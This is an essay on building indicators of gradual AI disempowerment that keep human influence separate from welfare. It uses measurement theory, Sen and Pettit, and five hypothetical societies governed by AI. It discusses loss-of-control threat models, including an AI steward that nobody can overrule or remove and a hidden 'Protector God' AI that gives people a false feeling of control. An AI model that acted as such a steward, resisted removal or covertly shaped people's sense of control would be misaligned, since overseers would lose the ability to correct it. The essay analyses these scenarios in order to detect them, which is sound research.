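# Measuring Human Influence Separately from Human Welfare in Indicators of AI Disempowerment

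## What influence, welfare and validity mean, and how the first two get mixed

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, because AI systems take over the work that these institutions now need people to do. It involves no revolt by machines, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, as when a firm buys a better forecasting system or a ministry automates a benefits office. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts this process with the abrupt takeovers that writers on AI safety more commonly discuss.

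Detecting a loss of human influence early requires indicators, but Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research institute RAND, find that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Part of the difficulty is separating influence from welfare. Human influence is the ability of people, singly or together, to change what a social system does by their own choices. Welfare is how well people's lives go, by income, health, satisfaction or any other standard of outcome. Disempowerment is a loss of human influence, whether or not welfare falls with it. An indicator that mixes influence with welfare could give a good score to a society whose people are healthy, rich and content but have no influence over what it does.

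### How people could come to lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues observe that large social systems serve human interests tolerably well, and they ask what keeps them that way. One reason is explicit control. People vote and choose what to buy, so politicians and firms that ignore them lose votes or sales. The other is implicit alignment, which arises because the systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, a firm needs workers, and a song or a doctrine needs people to pass it on. These dependencies protect people's interests even though nobody designed them to. For example, a government has to take a crowd's demands into account if its soldiers might refuse to fire on the crowd.

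AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the dependency, which leaves only explicit control. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the argument by a careers advice organisation, gives two examples of how that control might fail. In one, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. In the other, government officials find that they do not understand the AI running key services well enough to change what it does. The board and the officials keep all their formal power but can no longer use it without consequences they cannot accept.

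Losing influence can also lead to further loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, connects its findings to the societal argument by reasoning that as people drop out of the central systems, they have fewer ways to influence them. A person without a job, for example, cannot strike. Losses in one system also spread to others, since economic power shapes both political decisions and the stories a culture tells. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, with no practical way back.

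People disagree about whether any of this will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out how societies adopt and shape technology. 80,000 Hours lists other reasons for doubt: advanced AI may help people solve the problem, and systems that aren't scheming against anyone may never cause a catastrophe. These objections to the forecast don't weaken the case for measuring influence. They may strengthen it, because a critic who thinks institutions will preserve human influence needs data to show that they are doing so.

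### Two properties in one argument

In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. When they describe the end state, they call people disempowered if those people cannot command resources or influence outcomes. A system could therefore be perfectly aligned in this sense while nobody had any means of changing its course. Conversely, voters with complete control of their government can take it into a war that they later regret. The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between a person's freedom to bring about whatever goals they value and their freedom to achieve their own well-being.

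The disempowerment argument needs both influence and welfare, because its central claim is that losing influence eventually leads to results people do not want. Linking the two is fine in an argument, but it causes problems when someone builds an indicator and treats "do these systems still serve people?" and "can people still change these systems?" as one question.

Influence and welfare are easy to mix up. The abstract of the original paper refers to implicit alignment with human "interests", while the peer-reviewed version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, uses "preferences" instead. Interests are close to welfare, while preferences might include a wish to have a say, so the two words mean slightly different things. But neither means influence, since a capable ruler can satisfy the preferences of subjects who have no hold over him. In a note on why one might think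 that societal systems have served human interests so far, 80,000 Hours cites a larger population, greater wealth and longer lives. These are reasonable grounds for the claim, but they are all outcomes, and a statistician who tracked "alignment" using that list would end up measuring national income and life expectancy.

Kulveit and colleagues recognize that people can lose influence while remaining well off in absolute terms, which they call relative disempowerment. They describe how this could happen in each of their three systems. In the economy, output grows and people stay prosperous, but they steer less and less of what the economy does. In culture, people have plenty to enjoy but a shrinking part in shaping it. The state keeps people safe and provides good services, but its decisions depend less and less on its citizens. Absolute disempowerment is the harsher case, in which people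 also lose materially and may struggle to meet basic needs while the economy around them grows.

David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, asked in an interview with Wilbin how kings who once owned everything and held absolute power became figureheads with very little freedom to act. A constitutional monarch today has a better diet, housing and medical care than any absolute monarch of the seventeenth century, but those measures don't show how much power the office has lost.

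Other writers have since described the same endpoint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as a distinct kind of catastrophe, in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, perhaps while keeping their formal authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. This definition leaves out welfare, because it does not require that the goals be good or that people reach them.

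About a year after the paper, one of its co-authors admitted in the post *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that there is still a lot of confusion about what the term means, and that the concept and the argument for catastrophe seem "somewhat jumbled together" in his own mind and in the debate. His list includes losses of both welfare and influence. One of the ten ways is about companies and governments that pursue their goals until they destroy the things people need to survive, which is a loss of welfare. Another is about competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI without limit, which is a loss of influence.

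The same confusion can enter a research agenda. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and it summarises the research priorities set by Kulveit and colleagues. The first priority in its summary is to distinguish beneficial augmentation of human capabilities from problematic displacement of human influence. But a change can be beneficial and also displace influence, as when a hospital system makes better diagnoses than any doctor and no doctor can overrule it. Classifying changes as either beneficial or displacing leaves no category for such a system.

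### Constructs, indicators and contamination

Specialists in psychological and educational testing have terms for this problem, which a school exam can illustrate. A history teacher wants to know how much history her pupils know, so she sets written questions and counts the right answers. Knowledge of history is the construct, the thing she wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The mark is an indicator, an observable quantity that she takes as a sign of the construct. If she writes her questions in long, tangled sentences, a pupil who knows the period well but reads slowly gets a poor mark. Part of the mark then reflects reading ability, and that part is contamination.

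Construct validity is how well evidence and reasoning support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of the score and not to the test itself. He describes two faults, and a single test can have both. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences between scores that come from something other than the construct, and his example is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow, as a history test would be if it asked only about battles. Messick also applies validity well beyond exams, to measures of groups and institutions and to social indicators such as the school dropout rate.

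Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, and argue that it matters precisely when there is no accepted standard to compare a measure with. An employer can check an aptitude test against how well the people he hires then work, but there is no comparable record of how much influence a country's citizens really have. Support for an indicator of influence therefore has to come from many partial checks, and from a clear statement of what the indicator should and should not vary with.

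What counts as contamination depends on that statement. Messick notes that reading belongs in the score if a tester only wants to predict performance on a task that needs both reading and subject knowledge. Similarly, a government that wants one number for how well the arrival of AI is going may combine welfare and influence, but it should not then call the number a measure of influence.

Contamination can raise or lower a score. Hard sentences unfairly lower the slow reader's mark. Messick also describes irrelevant easiness, as when the format of a question holds clues that let a pupil answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. Including welfare in an index of influence similarly raises the score of a comfortable society whose people cannot change anything, so the index gives false reassurance in the situation it is meant to detect. For example, everyone could truthfully answer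 yes to the survey question "Does the government act in the interests of people like you?" under an AI system that governed well and that nobody could remove, even though the question seems to be about power.

This kind of fault is hard to spot in existing data. In many places people who have a say in government also live comparatively well, so an indicator of welfare can be mistaken for an indicator of influence as long as the two rise and fall together. Messick calls it a perennial empirical question how far the meaning of a score holds across groups and settings, and AI changes the setting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in experiments on people who work with AI. Scores may go up because the tool produces fluent text, so a researcher cannot conclude from them that human capability has improved. On the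 scale of a society, good results that AI produces could similarly be mistaken for evidence that people are in charge.

An indicator that excludes welfare can still be a poor measure of influence. The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticizes many proposed metrics for failing to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important. The share of code that AI writes does not measure welfare, but it is also weak evidence of who decides what the code is for.

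Some quantities relate partly to influence and partly to welfare, and money is a difficult case. Kulveit and colleagues count command over resources as part of what disempowered people lose, and consumer choice is one of their two main examples of explicit control. Yet income is also the most common measure of welfare. A household's spending can affect what firms make, and it also meets the household's needs. Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant to a construct is "a tricky and contentious issue", and here it probably makes sense to ask what the money can change. If a monthly payment covers every need but comes from a system that will produce the same things however people spend it, the payment adds to welfare and adds almost nothing to influence.

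### Why influence needs a measure of its own

Rising welfare can hide a loss of human influence, and *GAGI* (2026) proposes an index that would not reveal such a loss. The index is meant to track whether the gains from AI automation reach the population at large. It multiplies national output per head by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), then corrects for consumer prices and scales the result to a base year. Suppose that over ten years output per head rises from 50,000 to 60,000 at constant prices and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The adjusted figure rises from 30,000 to 39,000, a gain of 30 per cent. The gain would be the same whether elected bodies had made all the major decisions in those years or none of them. This is not a flaw in the index, which is meant to measure welfare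 and does so. But *GAGI* also proposes it as an early-warning indicator for regulators, and it can warn them only of a loss of welfare. By contrast, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, which mostly measures how far people, as opposed to AI systems, make and select culture.

A warning that rests on welfare may also come too late. 80,000 Hours describes a sequence in which firms and politicians who adopt AI early do well, which encourages their competitors to follow, and signs that the systems are drifting away from human interests appear only later. Welfare would then rise while influence declines. Moon and Boudreaux report that, on several theories, once human decision-making erodes past a certain threshold, people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to reclaim it. If that is right, by the time incomes or health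 begin to fall, people can no longer act on the figures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly warns that, in military settings, small decreases in human control may go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority.

The order of events is an assumption, though. AI could cut wages well before it weakened anyone's vote, and then an income index such as *GAGI* would be the earlier warning. This is a good reason to track welfare as well, in a separate series.

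The last reason to measure influence and welfare separately is that a measure combining them cannot test whether relative disempowerment will turn into absolute disempowerment. The claim that it will is causal, since it holds that losing influence now will cause a loss of welfare later. This claim matters a great deal because 80,000 Hours concedes that some futures of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI.

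An index that combines influence and welfare can seem to show that influence predicts later welfare even when it doesn't. Suppose an index *M* is the sum of influence *I* and welfare *W*, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of one. Suppose also that influence has no effect on later welfare, and that welfare in the next decade equals 0.9*W* plus a random term, with its variance unchanged. The correlation between *M* today and welfare in the next decade is then 0.9 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.64. A researcher who took *M* for a measure of influence would report that losing influence strongly predicts a fall in welfare, when the whole correlation comes from current welfare predicting later welfare.

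The opposite mistake is also possible. If AI raises welfare now and the loss of influence lowers it only decades later, *M* may stay flat while the damage begins, and the researcher will find no early decline to connect with the later one. With separate series, the researcher can at least check whether places where influence fell while welfare held up later did worse. Rentier states, which live on oil or mineral income and need little from their citizens, are an obvious place to start.

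## Deciding what counts as influence

Tracking influence as a separate series requires a rule for what counts as influence, and the everyday meaning of the word is not precise enough to serve as one. Suppose a woman always gets the medical treatment she would have picked, because her doctor knows her well. Some people would say she has influence over her treatment, and others would say only that she has a good doctor. Development economists and philosophers have argued over cases like hers since the 1980s, mostly in response to Amartya Sen, and most of their distinctions also apply to a society that relies on AI.

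### Well-being and agency

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures (published in 1985), Sen looks at people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and holds that neither can subsume the other. Well-being is how good a person's own life is. Agency is what a person can do for the goals they value, which may have nothing to do with their own good. Sen also separates achievement, what someone actually gets or brings about, from freedom, what they could get or bring about. Combining the two distinctions gives four concepts, which Keleher (2014) arranges in a grid in *Sen and Nussbaum*.

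| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | How well the person's life is going | The goals, of any kind, that the person has realised |
| **Freedom** | The good lives that are open to the person | The goals, of any kind, that the person is free to choose and bring about |

A man who eats well and is healthy has well-being achievement, regardless of how he gets his food. Well-being freedom distinguishes a person who fasts from one who starves. Both may be equally malnourished, but the one who fasts could eat, so Sen counts that person as better off.

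D'Agata (2017), in *Agency, socially contemplated*, illustrates agency freedom by retelling a story by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns about two sisters in a peaceful English village. Anna and Becca have the same level of well-being, and both believe that global corporations are undermining democracy. Anna goes to a demonstration, and the police arrest and jail her. Becca does not want to risk that and stays at home. Both sisters were free to protest, so both had agency freedom, and Anna used hers knowing that it could reduce her well-being. Agency achievement can also reduce a person's well-being. In an example from *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008), a volunteer works late into the evening at a homeless shelter. She does what she set out to do but goes home tired and anxious.

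An index of income and life expectancy measures well-being achievement. Measuring well-being freedom instead, which Sen calls capability, would still mix welfare into the measure of influence. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports his argument that ridding an area of malaria increases the capability of the people who live there, even though it gives them no extra options (they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area). On this view, a person's freedom grows whenever the lives open to them get better, so an AI system that wiped out a disease without consulting anyone would raise well-being freedom.

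Agency freedom is closer to influence but covers too much. Garza-Vázquez (2022), in *Collective Agency Freedom as the Engine of a Common Good Dynamic*, points out that well-being freedom is a subset of agency freedom, because a person's own well-being is one of the goals they may pursue. Someone who becomes able to afford cello lessons gains agency freedom but no more say over her town, her employer or her government. Human influence is the part of agency freedom that concerns what social systems do, and an indicator that also includes the rest will rise with prosperity.

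Sen also attaches a condition that an indicator of influence should probably drop. He ties agency to goals that people value and have reason to value, so identifying it involves some assessment of the goals themselves. Alkire remarks that this defines evil out of agency and makes the concept useless for analysing oppression, cruelty or theft. The condition would also lead assessors to score results again, for example by marking down a town's residents for voting to close their only library, even though the vote was an exercise of influence over the town.

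Martha Nussbaum, whose version of the capability approach is the best-known alternative to Sen's, does not accept the split between well-being and agency. She thinks the difference between being able to do something and actually doing it already covers everything important. A person who has a capability is free to choose whether to use it, so having a capability already involves agency. Keleher concludes that Nussbaum and Sen fundamentally agree about empowerment. That may be right as philosophy, but an indicator has to account for people like Anna, whose well-being falls because she acts on her convictions. A single scale of capability would not show clearly what happened to her.

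### Control and effective power

Sen also distinguishes control from effective power. People have control when they make the choices and direct the procedure themselves. In the simplest case their choice produces the result, but Alkire notes that, for Sen, a person can have control and still not get what they wanted. People have effective power when the result is what they would have chosen, even if others bring it about, as long as those others use their power "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it" (Sen, quoted in Alkire).

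People rely on effective power in much of ordinary life. Sen gives the example of police preventing street crime for people who do not want to be mugged. He also describes a patient who makes clear that she does not want a certain treatment and then loses consciousness. Sen holds that her liberty is well served if her doctors respect her wish, even though they think it lowers her chances of recovery. Keleher adds the postal service, which lets her send letters across great distances without deciding which van collects each one or which airport it passes through. She does not want that control, and having it would make her life worse.

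People have effective power over an outcome only if it happens because they would choose it. Keleher gives the example of Alex, who wants chocolate cake, and Bailey, who bakes one. Alex has a little effective power if Bailey bakes it because Alex would choose it, but none if Bailey makes it by mistake with the wrong mix. Similarly, voters who want peace in a distant country have effective power if their representative helps bring it about because they want it. If she acts only because she owns shares in an oil company that would profit from peace, the voters are lucky.

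In later work Sen also uses a looser idea, realised agency success, which a person has whenever their objectives come about, even if they had nothing to do with it. Keleher rejects this as a form of agency because Alex's accidental cake reflects no power that Alex has. Her objection also counts against indicators that measure realised agency success, such as how often government decisions agree with opinion polls. High agreement may mean that the government follows the public, or that both happen to want the same thing.

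Suppose an AI system runs a city's services and works out from surveys and past behaviour what residents would choose. It provides more night buses because they want them, and would have provided trams if they had wanted trams. Sen's condition holds, so the residents have effective power, but they have no control because no resident, council or electorate decided anything. If the system guesses wrong, they have no means of their own to get the buses.

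Residents have influence only if their wishes make a difference to the outcome, and a record of satisfied wishes cannot show that they do. Suppose the system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in a year, and in 90 of them the option most residents want is also the healthier one. A system that follows their wishes chooses what most residents want all 100 times, while one that pursues health and ignores their wishes still does so 90 times. A 90 per cent agreement rate could therefore make a city look responsive even if public opinion had no effect on its decisions. Only the other ten decisions distinguish the two systems, because the first chooses what most residents want in all ten and the second in none.

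Outcomes can also match what people want because whoever holds power has shaped their wants. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do more or less as she pleases, but at the end she tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to. An AI system that recommends the news, chooses the schoolbooks and then delivers what people say they want could produce the same match between wants and outcomes in a whole population. A measure of effective power would have to compare outcomes with what people wanted before the system influenced them, which is very hard to find out.

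### Freedom that depends on someone's goodwill

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) accepts Sen's view that people can be free without doing the choosing themselves, as long as their preferences are decisive. A person's preference for something is decisive if they get it because they prefer it. Pettit then argues that a preference is not decisive if it takes effect only through another person's favour.

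Pettit argues for this from a simpler case. Suppose a man wants to be out of prison, but would get what he wanted only if he wanted to be in prison. If getting what one wants were enough for freedom, he could free himself by learning to like his cell. That is absurd, so freedom requires that a person's preference be decisive whatever its content. Pettit then applies the same argument to favour. Suppose a man can do as he likes only while his master is fond of him. If that were enough for freedom, he could free himself by learning to flatter his master and put up with the humiliation. Pettit finds this just as hard to accept.

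Pettit's main example is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He hires excellent teachers, subsidises public helicopters and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. The subjects flourish, they may refuse any of the services, and the ruler will very probably stay generous. Pettit still denies that they have the freedom Sen is concerned with, because nothing obliges the ruler to continue. This is freedom as non-domination, which a person lacks if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if they never use it.

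In Pettit's account, others may act for people as long as those people accept the arrangement only because it delivers what they prefer, and would have it revised if it stopped doing so. He calls this virtual control. A democratic government can be under such control when it fears how voters will react, when it has to answer to campaigners whom people are content to have speak for them, or when its members have to live under the laws they make. In all of these cases, most citizens do little from day to day.

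Pettit offered this as a defence of Sen, but Qizilbash notes that Sen took it as a serious objection. In *Reply*, which answers Pettit and two other commentators, Sen (2001) calls himself "powerfully defended in some respects and engagingly challenged in others". According to Qizilbash, Sen answers Pettit with the example of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In one version nobody helps her. In another, volunteers always help her out of goodwill, and she goes wherever she likes. In a third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Pettit's view implies that she is unfree when the volunteers help her, just as she is when nobody does. Sen thinks this misses something important, since the volunteers' help makes her able to get about.

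Sen admits that his own approach has the opposite weakness. If one considers only whether the woman can move around, help from volunteers is equivalent to help from servants, and one misses her dependence on the volunteers. He concludes that freedom has several aspects and that Pettit's conception covers one of them. Qizilbash doubts that Pettit would object to that description.

Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach could account for dependence after all if it also counted self-respect, since relying on volunteers may hurt the woman's self-respect in a way that employing servants does not. This works for people who mind depending on others, but the contented subjects of a good AI system may not, and an indicator built on self-respect would then miss their dependence.

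Nussbaum raises a more general difficulty for Pettit. Some people depend heavily on others all their lives, and everyone does at some stage. Pettit answers that freedom as non-domination allows dependence on society in general and rules out only dependence that puts a person at another's mercy. That seems right for AI too. A hospital that cannot function without its software has not lost influence for that reason alone, but it has if the supplier can change how the software treats patients and the hospital can do nothing about it.

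An unremovable steward is a hypothetical AI system that governs well and that people can neither overrule nor replace. Neither Sen nor Pettit discusses one, but the ruler with the helicopters comes close, and their arguments suggest how they would judge it. Sen would count the good lives that the steward makes possible as a real gain in freedom. If the steward does what people want because they want it, he would add that they have effective power. He would also see a loss, because he cares about how results come about. Garza-Vázquez cites his view that a situation with a guaranteed high standard of living can still deserve a negative judgement if it keeps people out of public debates and decisions. Pettit would say that the people are not free, however well they live and however likely that is to last.

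Even if a machine has no whims, in practice people would depend on the goodwill of whoever trains and updates it. If nobody could alter the steward, Pettit's worry about favour would be much weaker. But his account of virtual control would still not apply, because it requires that people can revise the arrangement when it stops serving them. A steward that had to obey them would be like the woman's servants, and they could remove it.

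### Influence that people hold together

Most of these examples concern one person, but influence over an economy or a state rarely belongs to one person. Sen observes in the Dewey Lectures that "many liberties are not separately exercisable" and that effective power may have to refer to what all, or nearly all, members of a group would have chosen.

Asking whether each citizen's choice changed the outcome does not distinguish a country that votes from one run by a steward nobody can remove. If one side wins a referendum by 400,000 votes, no single voter changed the result, so the answer is no for every citizen, as it would be under the steward. But 200,001 people could have reversed the referendum result by switching sides, whereas no number of people could reverse the steward's decisions.

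Groups also have strengths and weaknesses that we cannot infer from their individual members. Alkire describes the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on collective agency, in which people achieve results they could reach only through interdependent effort. Bandura treats a group's confidence in its abilities as a property of the group, because talented individuals often perform badly together. He distinguishes collective agency from proxy agency, in which people get someone with expertise or influence to act for them, sometimes because they do not want the work and worry of acting themselves.

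Garza-Vázquez criticises existing measures for focusing mainly on whether individuals can make decisions about their own lives, and so missing whether they have a voice in what their options are. People who protest against a policy, for example, are trying to change which options exist, and a question about who decides on household purchases would not detect this. He proposes looking instead at people's freedom to imagine things together, organise around shared goals and achieve things together.

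His proposal suits the AI case well. Personal AI assistants could give each person more choices while people lost the habit of organising. Individual-level measures would then rise as collective influence fell. Whether this will happen is an open question that only group-level measures could settle.

A person's influence also depends on how other people use theirs. D'Agata makes this point about Anna, whose protest achieves nothing if hardly anyone else turns up. He also cites a survey that asked workers in several Mexican firms what happens when an employee proposes an improvement. About 20 per cent answered that the firm probably does not consider it, or does not consider it at all. These workers are free to propose changes, but managers decide whether their proposals have any effect.

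The phrase "all, or nearly all" in Sen's formula works for street crime, which almost everyone wants less of, but people disagree on most political questions, so there is no single outcome the group would have chosen. A designer measuring collective effective power therefore has to say whose wishes count and how to combine them, for instance by majority vote. This question hardly arises for collective control, because an election or a referendum already has a rule for turning many choices into one.

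### Four choices to write down before measuring

A designer's answers to these questions can reverse a society's score. Suppose a steward that cannot be removed always does what the majority wants, because the majority wants it. The society would score near the maximum on an index of collective effective power and near zero on an index of secure control. The designer therefore has to make four choices in writing before collecting any data, and should base the formulas and survey questions on them.

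An indicator of influence could measure either control or effective power. People sensibly delegate most things, and an index of control would fall each time they did so. It would also rise if someone handed them a thousand trivial decisions (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a tenth brand of washing powder with a vote). These are reasons to prefer effective power. But control is easier to measure, since an observer can find out who voted, who signed and who could have vetoed. Measuring effective power, as Alkire concedes, involves analysing the whole situation and predicting how others will act. Control also fits better with the definition of human influence, which refers to people's own choices. A reasonable compromise is to borrow from Pettit and count a delegated decision as influence when people can take it back.

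The designer must also choose between measuring the influence people exercise and the influence available to them. Exercised influence can be observed in votes, strikes, appeals and overridden decisions. But a year without strikes may mean that workers are satisfied or that they think striking is useless. Similarly, on the day Becca stayed at home, she had the same freedom as Anna. The word "ability" implies available influence, but that influence may exist only on paper, as with the corporate board that cannot afford to overrule its AI systems.

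Alkire reports a framework by Alsop and colleagues for assessing whether people have an opportunity to choose, whether they use it, and whether the choice brings about the result they wanted. An indicator of available influence could similarly record whether people have the power to overrule a system and what happened the last time somebody tried. "Result" must then mean that the system did what people had decided, because counting improvements in their lives would bring welfare back into the score.

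Another choice is whether to count influence that depends on someone's goodwill. Sen's example of the volunteers is the best argument for counting it, because a score of zero would give a woman who goes wherever she likes with their help the same score as one who cannot leave her house. Security is also a matter of degree, so any threshold will look arbitrary to someone. Pettit accepts that deciding how much dependence destroys freedom takes judgement.

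The argument for requiring security is stronger, though, when the aim is to detect disempowerment. An indicator that fully counts influence people hold only by favour will fall only when the favour ends, which may be too late to act. A designer can avoid a strict threshold by recording, for each power that people have, who could take it away and what they would lose by doing so. If a government began to get its revenue and labour from machines, the recorded loss would shrink even while the government still listened to its citizens.

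Finally, the designer has to decide whether to measure the influence of individuals or groups. Individual measures suit decisions that people make about their own lives, and they can show how influence is spread, such as between rich and poor or between men and women. Only collective measures make sense for a legislature or an economy. But a total for "humans" stays high even if a dozen executives direct all the AI systems and nobody else has any say, so a collective measure has to report separately on specific groups, such as a country's voters, a firm's workforce or the users of a public service.

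## Writing test scenarios in which an AI governs well

Once a designer has decided what counts as influence, she can check a proposed indicator before collecting any data. She writes short scenarios in which welfare stays the same while influence changes, or the reverse, and works out what value the indicator would take in each. Real countries don't work well for this check because influence and welfare mostly go together there. She can instead imagine an AI system that governs well, providing safety, hospitals and high incomes whether or not anyone has a say.

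### Five societies

Each scenario has to describe how well people live, who makes the decisions, what happens when people object, and who could replace the decision-maker. Suppose all five are set in a region of a million adults that needs 1,000 significant public decisions a year on matters such as taxes, hospital sites and school curricula.

- *Prosperous self-government.* Elected bodies and their officials make 900 of the decisions and leave 100 routine ones, such as bus timetables, to an AI system. They can reverse any of the system's decisions, and last year they reversed four. Life satisfaction averages 8 out of 10.
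- *Unremovable steward.* An AI system makes all 1,000 decisions by its own estimate of what is good for residents, and its estimates are excellent. Residents' requests have no effect on its decisions, and nobody can overrule or replace it. Life satisfaction averages 8.
- *Removable steward.* The same system makes the same 1,000 decisions with the same results. An elected assembly can cancel any of them by majority vote or dismiss the system at three months' notice, and it employs people who could take over the work. Last year nobody wanted to cancel anything. Life satisfaction averages 8.
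- *Poor self-government.* Elected bodies make all 1,000 decisions without any AI, and officials carry them out on a very small budget. Clinics often run out of medicine. Life satisfaction averages 4.
- *Consulting steward.* An AI system makes all 1,000 decisions and invites objections. Last year residents objected to 100 decisions and the system withdrew 95 of them. Nobody can make it withdraw the other five, and nobody can dismiss it. Life satisfaction averages 8.

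The two stewards produce identical results, but only one can be removed, so an indicator that gives them the same score cannot be measuring influence. One of the two self-governing societies is much poorer than the other, but residents of both can change what their government does, so an indicator of influence should give them similar scores. Asterisks in the table mark readings that depend on how influence is defined.

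| Scenario | Welfare | Influence | Definition that would change the influence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous self-government | High | High | None |
| Unremovable steward | High | Low | None |
| Removable steward | High | High* | Control that people use from day to day: low |
| Poor self-government | Low | High* | Reliable achievement of goals: lower |
| Consulting steward | High | Low* | Effective power: high |

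The removable steward scores high on human influence if a delegated decision counts as influence whenever people can take it back, but low if only the control people actually use counts, because the assembly did nothing all year.

How to score poor self-government is contentious because some definitions of control require success. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Excluding foregone conclusions is useful here because residents under the unremovable steward get good government whatever they do, just as they get a sunrise. But requiring reliable achievement lowers the score of a society that wants well-stocked clinics and cannot afford them. The paper's definition lets what counts as attainable depend on context, so a poor society could still be in control of modest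 goals. For an indicator of influence, it is simpler to check whether officials did what the voters decided. If residents voted for a well instead of a road and officials dug the well, the vote determined what they did. A low score would be correct if foreign creditors had set the budget and forbidden the well, because it would reflect lost influence rather than poverty.

The consulting steward scenario divides people who think effective power is enough from people who also require that nobody can take it away. Residents got 95 changes because they asked for them, not by luck, but they would get none next year if the system stopped listening. A reasonable compromise would be to score this society above the one with the unremovable steward and well below the one with the removable steward.

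The scenarios stipulate that the AI will keep governing well, however unlikely that is for a system nobody can remove. Doubts about this may be justified, but they are forecasts about welfare. Someone who gives the AI a low score because it will probably turn bad is scoring future welfare, and would have to raise the score if an engineer proved that the AI would stay good.

### Three indicators in the five societies

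The next table shows three simple indicators for these societies: average life satisfaction, the share of decisions that humans make, and the share of AI decisions that humans could and did reverse.

| Scenario | Life satisfaction | Decisions made by humans | AI decisions humans could and did reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous self-government | 8 | 90% | 4% |
| Unremovable steward | 8 | 0% | 0% |
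| Removable steward | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Poor self-government | 4 | 100% | No value |
| Consulting steward | 8 | 0% | 9.5% or 0% |

Life satisfaction fails completely as an indicator of human influence. It is the same under all three stewards, and it flags only the poor society, whose people have a great deal of influence.

An AI system could produce a feeling of control as well as satisfaction, so asking people how much control they feel they have would not reliably measure their influence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, the "Protector God", an almost all-powerful AI makes people happy by intervening only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. People in this scenario would report high satisfaction and plenty of control.

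The share of decisions made by humans is a better indicator. It is zero for the unremovable steward and high for both self-governing societies. But it is also zero for the removable steward, because delegation lowers the share even when people can take it back.

The recorded share of human decisions can also overstate human influence. Suppose the unremovable steward sent each decision to a clerk, who signed it. The share in official records would rise from 0 to 100 per cent with no change in who decides. Something close to this already happens with ordinary software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a 2026 Starbucks advertising campaign in South Korea that caused public outrage, apparently because of a slogan an AI tool had produced. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added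 late and never submitted for approval. The process would still have scored well on a count of human sign-offs.

The share of AI decisions that humans could and did reverse also gives the two stewards the same score, although it looks like the best of the three indicators because it concerns power over the system. Nobody reversed anything under the removable steward because nobody wanted to. If that steward had governed badly, the assembly might have cancelled 200 decisions, and the indicator would have risen to 20 per cent. The score therefore depends partly on how well the system governs, so welfare contaminates this indicator too, though here better government lowers the score.

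The consulting steward scenario reveals a different weakness, which is that the score depends on what counts as a reversal by humans. If withdrawn decisions count, the score is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5 per cent, more than twice the figure for the prosperous society that governs itself. If only reversals that need no consent from the system count, the score is zero. The phrase "could and did reverse" allows either reading, so two research teams could publish opposite results from the same records. In the poor society, which has no AI, the indicator is undefined because its denominator is zero.

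A researcher can fix most of these faults by replacing the single share with two separate questions about every decision, whoever made it: could people have reversed it without the decision-maker's consent, and what happened when they tried? Under the removable steward, people could have reversed all 1,000 decisions without its consent, but they never tried. Under the consulting steward, they could have reversed none without its consent, although 95 of 100 requests succeeded. In both self-governing societies, people could have reversed every decision.

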